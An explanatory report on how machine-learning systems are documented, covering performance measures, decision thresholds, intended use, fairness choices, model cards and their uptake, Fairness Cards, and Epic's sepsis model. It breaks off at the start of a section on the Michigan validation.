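# Reporting on machine-learning systems: performance measures, intended use, features, thresholds and fairness choices

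## What a report on a machine-learning system can disclose

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its own rule from examples. A hospital might supply the records of several thousand past patients and note which ones developed an infection, and the program looks for a pattern linking the records to the outcome. The resulting model gives each new patient a score. Police forces use such systems to match faces, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate, and employers to sort applications.

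The developer, the organisation that builds a system, learns much about it that nobody can learn from its scores. A report is whatever the project discloses about the finished system to people outside the team, in any form, such as a journal article, a manual, a regulatory filing or a web page. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, depends on that report, as do other stakeholders, meaning anyone who relies on the system or is affected by it. The most familiar figure in such reports is accuracy, the share of cases that the system gets right. A highly accurate system can still be useless, and even a truthfully reported accuracy figure omits most of what a buyer, a nurse or a defendant needs to know.

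### Reporting as a stage of the project

The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, treats reporting as a separate stage of a project. Its guide for developers, *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), divides a project into design, development and deployment, and then into fourteen smaller stages. Reporting is the last stage of development, after testing and before anyone installs the system. By then the team already has logs, test results and notes on the data, but the separate stage is meant to make them consider what stakeholders and end users will later need to know.

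The 2022 guide covers this stage in two sentences. It expects a team to report its performance measures, such as accuracy metrics and decision thresholds. (A decision threshold is the score at or above which the system flags, matches or selects a case.) It says a report "can (and should)" also include the intended use, details of the features, the distributions of the training and testing data, and the ethical considerations raised by these decisions, such as fairness constraints or the use of politically sensitive demographic features. Nearly the same passage appears in Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021), where it covers only the model. The 2022 guide extends it to every component the team has engineered, which is an improvement because the threshold, or the screen on which a nurse sees an alert, may be outside the model.

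In *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) named poor reporting as one of four sources of failure, alongside bad data, changes of environment and errors in modelling. When reporting is poor, people may use a model in ways the developer did not intend. Intended use is the task, users and setting for which the developer says it built the system, and a deployer who never learns it cannot tell when its own use differs. Saria and Subbaswamy noted that machine learning had few reporting standards compared with transport or pharmaceuticals. They welcomed early proposals such as model cards, a short standard form, but left open what a report must contain and who should enforce those requirements.

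### Who reads a report, and what they have to decide

The *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documentation from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, nonprofits and researchers, lists a range of likely readers, including developers, purchasers, end users, compliance teams, external auditors and marketing departments. These readers want different things because they face different decisions.

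A hospital's purchasing committee deciding whether to acquire a system will want to know whether it worked on patients like the hospital's own and how many alerts a day staff would have to answer. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that the US Food and Drug Administration wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, recognises that buyers may need detailed information at this stage. It also suggests that makers explain how a hospital can run its own acceptance test on site.

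A user, such as a nurse who receives an alert, has to decide what to do about one person. She needs to know how likely such an alert is to be right and in what circumstances the system tends to fail. She also needs to know whether the maker meant the output to inform a professional's judgement or to replace it. The FDA and its partners use this distinction as their example of how a clear statement of intended use helps to control risk.

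Regulators and auditors decide whether a system may enter or stay in service and whether it complies with the law. They need evidence they can check of which data the developer tested on, how it ran the test, and what the results were for each group of people. They also need information about known gaps, such as a patient population that barely appears in the training data.

To decide whether to contest a result and on what grounds, the person scored needs to know that a system played a part, what information about her went into it, and what it was predicting. Partnership on AI observes that people in this position, such as those to whom a model assigns a credit score, have a stake in the documentation but are less likely to know that it could exist. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Development Phase Activity Booklet* (2025), part of an ethics framework that the ministry produced with the Turing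 Institute, gives redress for people harmed as one of its reasons for documenting a model.

One document will rarely serve all of these readers. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) note that the technical detail one audience seeks can be incomprehensible to another. They suggest separate versions for separate audiences, though keeping them all current takes more work. They also expect the public version, which is usually the only one the person scored has, to be less detailed than the one that customers or regulators receive.

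### Accuracy and its alternatives, in 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have an illness that doctors want to catch early. The base rate, or share of patients who have the illness, is 5%. The model gives each patient a score, and the hospital picks a threshold for flagging patients. A low threshold flags 2,300 patients, of whom 400 are ill and 1,900 are well. A high threshold flags 485, of whom 200 are ill and 285 are well. The hospital could also choose not to use the system and flag nobody.

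| | Low threshold | High threshold | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients caught | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Ill patients missed | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 285 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 41% | none |
| Accuracy | 80% | 94% | 95% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, which at the low threshold is 400 of the 500 ill patients. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 1,900 of the 9,500 well patients. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 400 of 2,300. Accuracy is the share of all patients that the system classifies correctly, here 400 ill patients and 7,600 well ones, or 8,000 of 10,000.

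If the hospital judged by accuracy alone, its best policy would be to flag nobody, which would miss all 500 ill patients but be right 95% of the time. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the further a condition's frequency is from one half, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by putting everybody in the larger class. An accuracy of 94% for a rare condition therefore means very little to a reader who doesn't know the base rate.

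Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse, but they serve different readers. Sensitivity is the proportion of people who turned out to be ill that the system caught, which is useful to a regulator with a year of records. PPV is the proportion of alerts that are correct. It is more useful to a nurse responding to an alert, because she does not yet know whether the patient is ill. Van Calster and colleagues call PPV the more clinically relevant of the two for this reason. If the report does not disclose that roughly five out of six alerts at the low threshold are false, nurses will find this out only by using the system.

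PPV also depends on where the hospital is. Imagine a second hospital where the illness is rarer, with a base rate of 2%, and suppose that the low threshold keeps its sensitivity of 80% and its false positive rate of 20%. Among 10,000 patients there are now 200 who are ill, and the system catches 160 of them. There are 9,800 who are well, and it flags 1,960. PPV is 160 out of 2,120, or about 7.5%. The general formula is:

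PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The model's accuracy is exactly 80% at both hospitals, but a nurse at the second gets about twelve false alarms for every true one, while a nurse at the first gets fewer than five. A buyer can work this out in advance only if the report gives sensitivity, the false positive rate and the threshold behind them. PPV reported without the base rate of the test population does not show how reliable the alarms will be elsewhere.

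Developers often report a measure that involves no threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random true case higher than a random non-case. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every ill patient above every well one has an AUROC of 1. Some researchers advise against using it for rare conditions because they think it hides how hard it is to get both good sensitivity and good PPV. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They consider AUROC a clear measure of how well a model separates cases from non-cases, and misleading only when people treat it as a measure of usefulness, which no AUROC value is high enough to establish. For the 10,000 patients, for example, the low and high thresholds belong to one model and share one AUROC, so a reader who has only that figure cannot tell whether the hospital will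 get 2,300 alerts or 485.

### The threshold and the price of a missed case

Choosing between those thresholds means deciding how many false alarms are worth one more caught case. The decision becomes explicit when the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequencies. Among patients whom a calibrated model gives a 10% chance of illness, about 10% are ill. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same, but doctors who followed the model would advise even women at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

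Suppose a calibrated score gives a patient a probability p of being ill. Treating her does harm if she is well, which has probability 1 − p, and leaving her untreated does harm if she is ill. If a missed case is k times as bad as a false alarm, treatment is the better choice whenever p × k is greater than 1 − p. The two sides are equal at the threshold t, so k = (1 − t)/t. A hospital that sets the threshold at 0.1 is therefore counting one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms. At 0.05 it would be nineteen false alarms, and at 0.5 it would be one.

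The ADNEX model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and doctors often recommend a threshold of 10% for choosing between advanced and conservative surgery. Van Calster and colleagues applied this threshold to 894 women with ovarian tumours. The model classed 578 of them as high risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one, and it missed 20 malignant tumours. How good that result is depends on how one weighs unnecessary major surgery against an undertreated cancer. Clinicians from different countries, asked for a reasonable range of thresholds, gave values from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, while a 40% threshold means accepting at most 1.5, so specialists considering the same decision differed by a factor of more than twelve.

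Data cannot settle such a disagreement, so the threshold is an ethical choice as well as a technical one. In the example of the 10,000 patients, moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 200 more ill people and adds 1,615 false alarms, about eight for each extra case. If a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, the low threshold is better. If it is as bad as four, the high threshold is clearly better, and the low one does more harm than switching the system off. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, and by that measure flagging nobody scores higher than using either threshold.

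A team can also make the choice without noticing. Teams often let software choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (specificity is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves alone). Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine, and implicitly places the best threshold at the base rate. If 5% of patients are ill, one missed case then counts as much as nineteen false alarms, a weighting that nobody at the hospital has agreed to. The UK Ministry of Justice sensibly asks project teams in a questionnaire whether they have signed off the error rates with the appropriate stakeholders. This agreement matters even more outside medicine, because the two kinds of error often affect different people. When a welfare office screens claims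 for fraud, a missed case costs the public money, while a false alarm harms an honest claimant.

All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, and a report should give evidence that they are. Among the 894 women, ADNEX had underestimated the risk: there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. A surgeon who acted at a stated 10% was generally acting at a somewhat higher true risk, and so was unintentionally accepting fewer than nine false alarms per missed cancer. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, sensitivity rose, specificity fell, and accuracy at the 10% threshold got markedly worse. A team that tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the correction had harmed the model. Van Calster and colleagues do not include accuracy in their short list of essentials for reports on medical models. They ask for AUROC, a calibration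 plot, a plot of the scores for cases and non-cases, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting the false positives by the relative harm that the threshold implies.

### What the model takes in, what it predicts and where its data came from

Performance figures measure how well a model does its task. The rest of the Turing list covers what that task is and whether the test resembled real use.

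A feature is an input to the model, such as age, blood pressure or postcode. Leaving a feature out can do as much harm as including one. Leslie and colleagues, for example, mention a diagnostic model whose makers drop the indicators of deprivation. A list of features lets a doctor notice that omission and helps a defendant find an error in her own record.

The target, or label, is the quantity that the model learns to predict. It is defined by the outcome column in the training records, which may differ from what the system's name suggests. For instance, a model for finding sick patients can learn only from what the hospital recorded about who was sick.

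A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody has measured. No database records whether a child is "at risk", so a developer might train a model on whether the authorities took the child into care within six months of a visit from child protective services. Leslie and colleagues use this example to ask whether the substitute is reasonable. It may not be, since an endangered child whom no one removed would count as safe in the records. Features can be proxies too. The UK Ministry of Justice warns its teams that postcode can stand in for race, and income for gender, so a model can still use information about race after the developer deletes the "race" column.

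Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a model for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays that performed well at the hospital that supplied its training data but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. The same can happen in one place over time, as habits and populations change.

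The usual precaution against unexpected failure is external validation, which means testing the model on data from a place or time not used to build it. Testing it on records held back from the same hospital is only internal validation, which the pneumonia model would have passed. Leslie and colleagues therefore want the report to include the training and testing distributions. A buyer can then compare the ages, illnesses and base rate in the test data with those of her own patients.

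An average can also conceal a failure inside a single population. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the patients in a large group and 50% of those in a small group that makes up one-twentieth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 88%, which seems acceptable. Disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group or condition, reveals the problem. Partnership on AI recommends it, and also recommends that documentation clearly state a much higher false positive rate for one group as a limit on use.

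A fairness constraint requires some measure to be similar across groups, and the developer can impose it during or after training. *Ethical Assurance* describes an imaginary team that is building a tool to sort incoming patients by urgency. The team worries that the tool will serve some groups worse, so it selects a constraint that promotes health equity, builds it into the model, verifies it in testing and then reports on it. Burr and Leslie argue that reporting that the tool "is fair" would not be enough, because a reader would not know which notion of fairness the team meant. Common measures of fairness can conflict, so a team that equalises one may widen the gap on another. A useful report therefore names the measure and the groups, and gives the results with and without the constraint.

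### What developers keep back

There are arguments for disclosing less. Partnership on AI acknowledges that details of an evaluation can help someone manipulate a system, and that people may change their behaviour to change their score. It also notes that activists sometimes probe systems to expose harm to vulnerable groups, so openness can protect people too. Amironesei and Dunietz add the privacy of people in the training data and the protection of trade secrets as reasons to disclose less. But Partnership on AI suggests that a developer who has stated a model's limits plainly may gain some protection from liability when a third party misuses it.

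These risks are greater for some items on the Turing list than for others. A fraudster who learns which features a welfare model uses can adjust a claim accordingly, but seems unlikely to gain much from knowing the model's false positive rate or reading a description of the people in the test data. The risks may be a fair reason to withhold some features, but they are a poor reason to withhold error rates.

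The official templates are not very strict on this point. The voluntary template drafted by Amironesei and Dunietz has eight main fields for documenting a model. Only the field that identifies the model is compulsory. The governance field is recommended, and the fields for intended use, training and evaluation are optional because, they explain, the template must be flexible enough for every context. They also offer a more detailed default profile with further requirements, and anyone may write a stricter profile for a particular sector. A developer could conform to the basic template with a document that names the model and gives no figures on how well it works.

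## Model cards: a proposed standard form and how it has been filled in

The best-known standard form for reporting on a model is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish one with every trained model they release. The card would explain in one or two pages what the model is for, how the developer tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom were at Google, were responding to failures that were discovered only after systems were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. Any documents that came with these systems contained very little that would have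 warned a buyer.

### The nine sections

| Section | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, its features, any fairness constraints, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The main uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Which groups, instruments and surroundings could affect performance, which of them the developer tested, and why the two lists differ |
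| Metrics | Which performance measures and decision thresholds, the reasons for choosing them, and how uncertain the results are |
| Evaluation data | Which test datasets, why those, and how the developer prepared them |
| Training data | The same, or at least the mix of groups if the data are confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, foreseeable harms, and steps taken against them |
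| Caveats and recommendations | Further tests needed, groups missing from the test data, and advice to users |

The template covers most of the Turing list, including features and fairness constraints, which share a line under model details. It has no entry for the target, so a developer who simply worked down the template could leave it out. Both of the paper's example cards do define what the model predicts, one under intended use and the other under training data.

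The developer gives both the threshold and the reason for choosing it under metrics. Mitchell and colleagues give surveillance as an example. The people running a system may want it to miss as little as possible, while the people it watches may care more about false alarms. A card should therefore list all the error rates and make clear which ones the developer prioritized. Mitchell and colleagues would like digital cards to include a slider that shows performance at other thresholds. A hospital that disagreed with the developer about how serious a missed case is could then look up the figures for its own choice.

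The entry for out-of-scope uses, modelled partly on warning labels for food and toys, covers uses that somebody might reasonably try but shouldn't. A list of intended uses alone leaves these ambiguous. If a developer says only that a model identifies plants in the Pacific Northwest, a gardener in Spain cannot tell whether it failed on Spanish plants or was never tested on them.

The two lists of factors deal with a similar ambiguity in test results. For example, skin type is relevant to face detection, but the developer may have no test photographs labelled by skin type. If the card gave results for men and women without mentioning skin type, a reader might assume that skin type made no difference.

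Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations of groups, because results for single groups can mislead. They cite a failed lawsuit from 1976 in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

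### A smile detector and a toxicity scorer

The paper's first example is a card for a model that classifies faces in photographs as smiling or not smiling. Its developers trained and tested it on separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The intended uses are playful or assistive, such as finding the smiling pictures in an album or describing images to blind people. Detecting emotion is out of scope because the labellers judged how each face looked, not what the person felt.

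The card gives four error rates for men and women and for younger and older people. Besides the false positive rate, it reports the false negative rate, which is the share of smiling faces that the model misses. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong, or one minus PPV, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" predictions that are wrong. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, and men as a whole have a higher false negative rate than women. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that more training on pictures of older men might help, and that the model may not suit a diverse audience.

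Part of the gap for older men could arise because a smaller share of them were smiling in the CelebA photographs. That lower base rate alone would raise their false discovery rate, just as it lowered PPV at the second hospital in the earlier example. The card does not state the share of smiling faces in each group, but readers can estimate it from the error rates, which is a good reason to publish several of them.

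The example's treatment of the threshold falls short of the paper's own standard. The only reason given for choosing 0.5 is that all four error rates then lie in the same range, between 0.04 and 0.14. That is convenient for a chart but unrelated to whether a missed smile or a falsely detected one matters more to the people using the model. The treatment of factors is better. The card lists age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, and includes the reason the developers tested only age and gender, which is that CelebA has no labels for the others. It also identifies skin type as a known source of disproportionate errors, so readers can see that its effect on this model's errors is an important open question.

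The second example is a card for a model that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive them out of a discussion. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, developed the model in 2017 to help human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments. Fully automated moderation is outside the model's intended use. The testers inserted words for different identities into template sentences, some toxic and some harmless, so that every group appeared in both kinds. The first version did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual". After Jigsaw's work on bias, the fifth version performed much more evenly across groups. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that each release needs its own card.

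However, this card contains no threshold. It reports "pinned AUC", a variant of AUROC that measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments for each group. A website owner who plans to hide every comment that scores above 0.8 cannot tell from this measure how many harmless comments about gay people that would remove.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its maker's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent them from misleading readers, deliberately or not, and also wanted outside audits and better channels for user feedback. This is a serious weakness, because the developer chooses the test data, the groups, the measure and the threshold, and can make a model look better than it is without stating anything false.

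Among related forms, a datasheet describes a dataset, and IBM's FactSheets describe a whole AI system rather than the model alone. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared three such frameworks and found that only FactSheets cover how the developer will keep checking accuracy after release. For scientific papers, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *reforms*, present the REFORMS checklist of 32 questions, which 19 researchers agreed on. It begins with the population the paper makes its claim about, a question that would improve most model cards. Kapoor and colleagues exclude everyday commercial prediction, partly because it is often easy to see later whether such predictions came true. That is too optimistic for some of the systems in this report, since a welfare office that investigates only the claims its model flags, for example, will never find out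 about the frauds it missed.

### What developers put in their cards

Publishing a model card is mostly voluntary, except in fields such as US clinical software, where a federal rule imposes a similar duty. Most of the evidence on what developers do comes from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that displays a card on a model's page if the developer has written one.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Software then searched the cards for keywords that indicate particular sections.

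| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even these figures overstate how much the cards report, because a section can be present and contain very little. When Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic, they detected results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Software that looks for sentences may miss tables, so the true share could be higher. Results were usually averages over a whole test set, with no breakdown by group. Of the sections on use, 58.2% explained what the model was for, but only 8.1% mentioned misuse or out-of-scope uses. Model-building tools had automatically inserted the text in 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact.

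Cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of Hugging Face models have a card, though the median card has only 238 words. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) found cards for 993 of 1,000 popular models, but only 231 of the 926 cards in English had at least 1,000 words, excluding code.

It is harder to say whether the cards have become more informative, because studies measure this in different ways. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) classified eleven kinds of information in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards had something on evaluation metrics, about 65% on safety evaluation, and about 60% each on bias and on out-of-scope uses. They write that several critical categories fell below 50%, but the only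 such rate they state is for interpretability (about 20%). They also found that developers often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail.

Mamirov and colleagues' figure for evaluation is six times that of Liang and colleagues. Some of the difference may be real improvement, but the methods also differ. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including those of hobbyists, and relied on keywords. Mamirov and colleagues picked cards to cover a range of models, and classified information whatever its heading. They found 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about usage alone, so a keyword search could easily miss information. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 159,000 models, which found information on bias for only 18%.

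Mamirov and colleagues also propose a scoring scheme for documentation. They describe it as having 23 items, although their table lists 36. Intended use counts for 10% of the score and safety evaluation for 25%. No item covers decision thresholds or how well the model does its ordinary task, so a developer could earn full marks without disclosing either.

Puhlfürß and colleagues compared 26 guidelines on AI ethics with ten model cards, five that earlier researchers had praised and five for models trending in early 2025. All ten described the data, the training and the results. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the trending ones did. The cards rarely described the factors that affect accuracy, which were central to the original proposal.

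Keyword counts can also overstate what model cards cover. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. They found that 498 had a card and that 256 touched on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But their keywords for this category include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's reasoning capabilities would count.

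Machine-readable records also have problems. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines automatically generated inventories for about 97,940 Hugging Face models. The limitations field is filled in for 16.7% of the models, the safety risks field for 9.8%, and the intended use field for none. The zero probably reflects how the software extracted the information. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. A regulator who relied on the inventories would wrongly conclude that no developer states an intended use.

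*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports only a weak positive correlation between how complete a model card was and how well the model performed, based on a manual inspection of 500 cards.

### Whether readers use them, and why writers leave gaps

There is much less research on whether cards help people make better decisions. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were sparse or missing. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch, but the 26 in the first batch did no better than the comparison models. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. Even a consistent rise would show only that people are more willing to download a model with a detailed card,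 not that they had picked the right model for their purpose.

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying decisions in *Impact Assessment Card*. Their card, which is related to the model card, presents a system's risks, benefits and safeguards in plain terms. They asked 235 people (AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public) to write emails supporting or opposing two imaginary supermarket systems, one recognising customers' faces at the checkout and the other reading number plates in the car park. Each participant used the card for one email and a longer report with similar content for the other. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document a participant had used. Compliance experts averaged 3.59 with the card and 2.31 with the report, while members of the public averaged 2.92 and 1.91. People also finished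 faster with the card.

This is good evidence that a short, well-designed document helps people find and use information. But emails got the top rating for drawing on risks, data, benefits and safeguards, all of which the card sets out, so the scoring may have favoured the card. The experiment also measured how well people argued for either side, not whether the card led them to a sounder choice. Brevity may also have a drawback. Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bracamonte and others in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand but trusted the AI slightly less after reading a short one.

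Another approach is to give different readers different views of the same evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool with a technical mode for researchers and a plain-language summary for regulators and other readers. If nobody documented how the testers prompted a model, the summary includes a sentence disclosing the omission. The people interviewed about the tool were enthusiastic, and one remarked on how much time it saved, but their enthusiasm does not show that they understood the results correctly.

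Developers may leave some sections empty because they are hard to write. In a survey described in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, respondents ranked the sections on uses and on limitations and risks as the hardest. There is still little evidence from developers themselves. Winecoff, Madaio and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 13 developers of generative models, note how little researchers knew about documentation practices on open platforms.

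Writing time alone is unlikely to explain this, since the cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment took 40 minutes each on average. Getting the information to put in them is harder. A developer who never tested a model on older patients cannot report results for them, however good the template. Automated drafting has the same problem. When Toma and colleagues had a language model draft 48 cards from developers' files and papers, 54% of the drafts were entirely correct, but they resembled the originals least in sections that need judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, found that different language models wrote very similar entries for ethical considerations, mostly because the source documents contained so little about them.

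Developers also have weak incentives to fill in cards fully. Mamirov and colleagues point to the expense of safety testing, the fear of helping competitors and the fact that no one checks the result. Users do not appear to punish omissions either. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, downloads had almost no relation to how much information on safety and governance a card contained. That amount depended mainly on which company had written the card.

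### Intended use when a model can do almost anything

Mitchell and colleagues designed their card around models with a specific task, although they let developers define intended use as broadly as they liked. A general-purpose language model can summarise a patient's notes, write software or rank job applications, so it has no single target, decision threshold or test population. Google has adapted its recent cards to generative models, according to its *Model Cards* site. But if a developer enters "generating text" under intended use, the entry is accurate but too broad for a hospital to check its own plans against.

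Chae and colleagues add that the developer of an open-weight model cannot see or control what happens after release. Anyone may retrain the model, which may remove its safeguards. They propose a "safety card" that still has boxes for intended and out-of-scope uses but puts more weight on things the developer knows. These include which other models were used to develop it, for instance to generate its training data, and how it behaved when testers disguised a harmful request as role-play or built up to it over several turns. The developer would also list known failures and what it had not tested, but safety benchmarks would be optional.

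They also want each card to work with a licence and an acceptable use policy, which is a list of prohibited uses. Only 21% of the 500 models had such a policy, and 61% came with standard permissive licences, which allow few restrictions on use. A prohibition is also a poor substitute for a statement of intended use. For example, an employer cannot learn from a policy against illegal discrimination whether the model ranks applicants reliably.

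California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to state a model's intended uses in the transparency report they publish with it. According to Chae and colleagues, most open-weight models fall outside the law because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer can meet the intended-use requirement by truthfully listing coding, research and writing, without giving an error rate for any of them.

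A firm that turns a general model into a hiring tool may be the first to know the target, the threshold and the people the tool will score. It therefore has to write most of the missing report itself, but it needs the original developer for facts it cannot find out alone, such as where the training data came from.

Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. They answer that readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That is a fair defence of cards for firms that build on a model, but it hardly applies to job applicants rejected by the finished tool.

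### Fairness Cards

Claims about fairness are especially hard to interpret for general-purpose models, because the result depends on what the tester asks the model to write. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women who worked as chief executives, nurses, engineers or teachers. They measured how often the texts contained words from a list of stereotypes. The rate for the worst-affected group was 23% in stories, 13% in notes on workplace incidents, 6.5% in descriptions of job applicants and 4% in memos from a personnel department. The model would therefore meet a 5% limit only on the memos.

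The experiment is more about how often stereotypes appear than about unequal treatment. It shows that a stereotype rate means little without the prompts that produced it. It does not show one auditor finding equality where another finds a gap, because all four groups were above 5% in the stories and looked nearly identical across all requests combined.

Vladimirova and colleagues therefore propose a Fairness Card to accompany any generative model that someone deploys or claims to have made fairer. It has eight required fields:

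- the model, its version, and how the product differs from the underlying model
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- the harms in question, and whose view of harm the developer adopted
- the groups and combinations of groups tested
- the test procedure
- the measures and the limits for passing or failing
- any remedies tried, with their side effects
- plans for monitoring after release

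The test procedure field goes furthest beyond an ordinary model card. The developer uses it to report the prompts and their variations, the number of samples, the settings that control randomness, and how refusals were handled. A model that refuses more requests about one religion than another can look fair if the tester discards the refusals. The developer must also justify the limit for passing, much as Mitchell and colleagues wanted a reason for every decision threshold.

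One objection is that a standard form would encourage box-ticking and make contested judgements look objective. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that they are standardising disclosure, not the definition of fairness, so that disagreements become visible. They concede that a developer could still choose prompts that produce favourable results, although a critic who knew the prompts could try others. They also say that the need would be less urgent if large studies found that verdicts stayed the same across prompts, refusals and scoring methods. A more important limit is that a Fairness Card does not directly address decisions that allocate jobs, credit or public services. Applicants for these need to know the error rates for people like them at the threshold the deployer uses.

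## The Epic sepsis model: performance in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids lowers the risk of death, but the signs are often ambiguous at first, so many hospitals use software to look for patients at risk. One of the most common tools in the United States is Epic Systems' sepsis model, which runs inside the company's electronic record system. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used that record system. By then the sepsis model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, but there was almost no independent evidence of how well it worked.

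### What Epic told its customers

The first version of the model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The software recalculates each patient's score as often as every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

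Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic also gave at least one customer PPV figures. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) describes an Epic report that put PPV at 16% with a threshold of 4 and at 50% with a threshold of 40. At the lower threshold, about five in six alerts were false, which a buyer could not have learned from the AUROC.

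Epic denies keeping the model secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that customers could find accuracy figures on its user website (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 2021). This access serves a hospital's purchasing committee reasonably well but does little for patients or for outside researchers who might check the figures.

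### The Michigan validation

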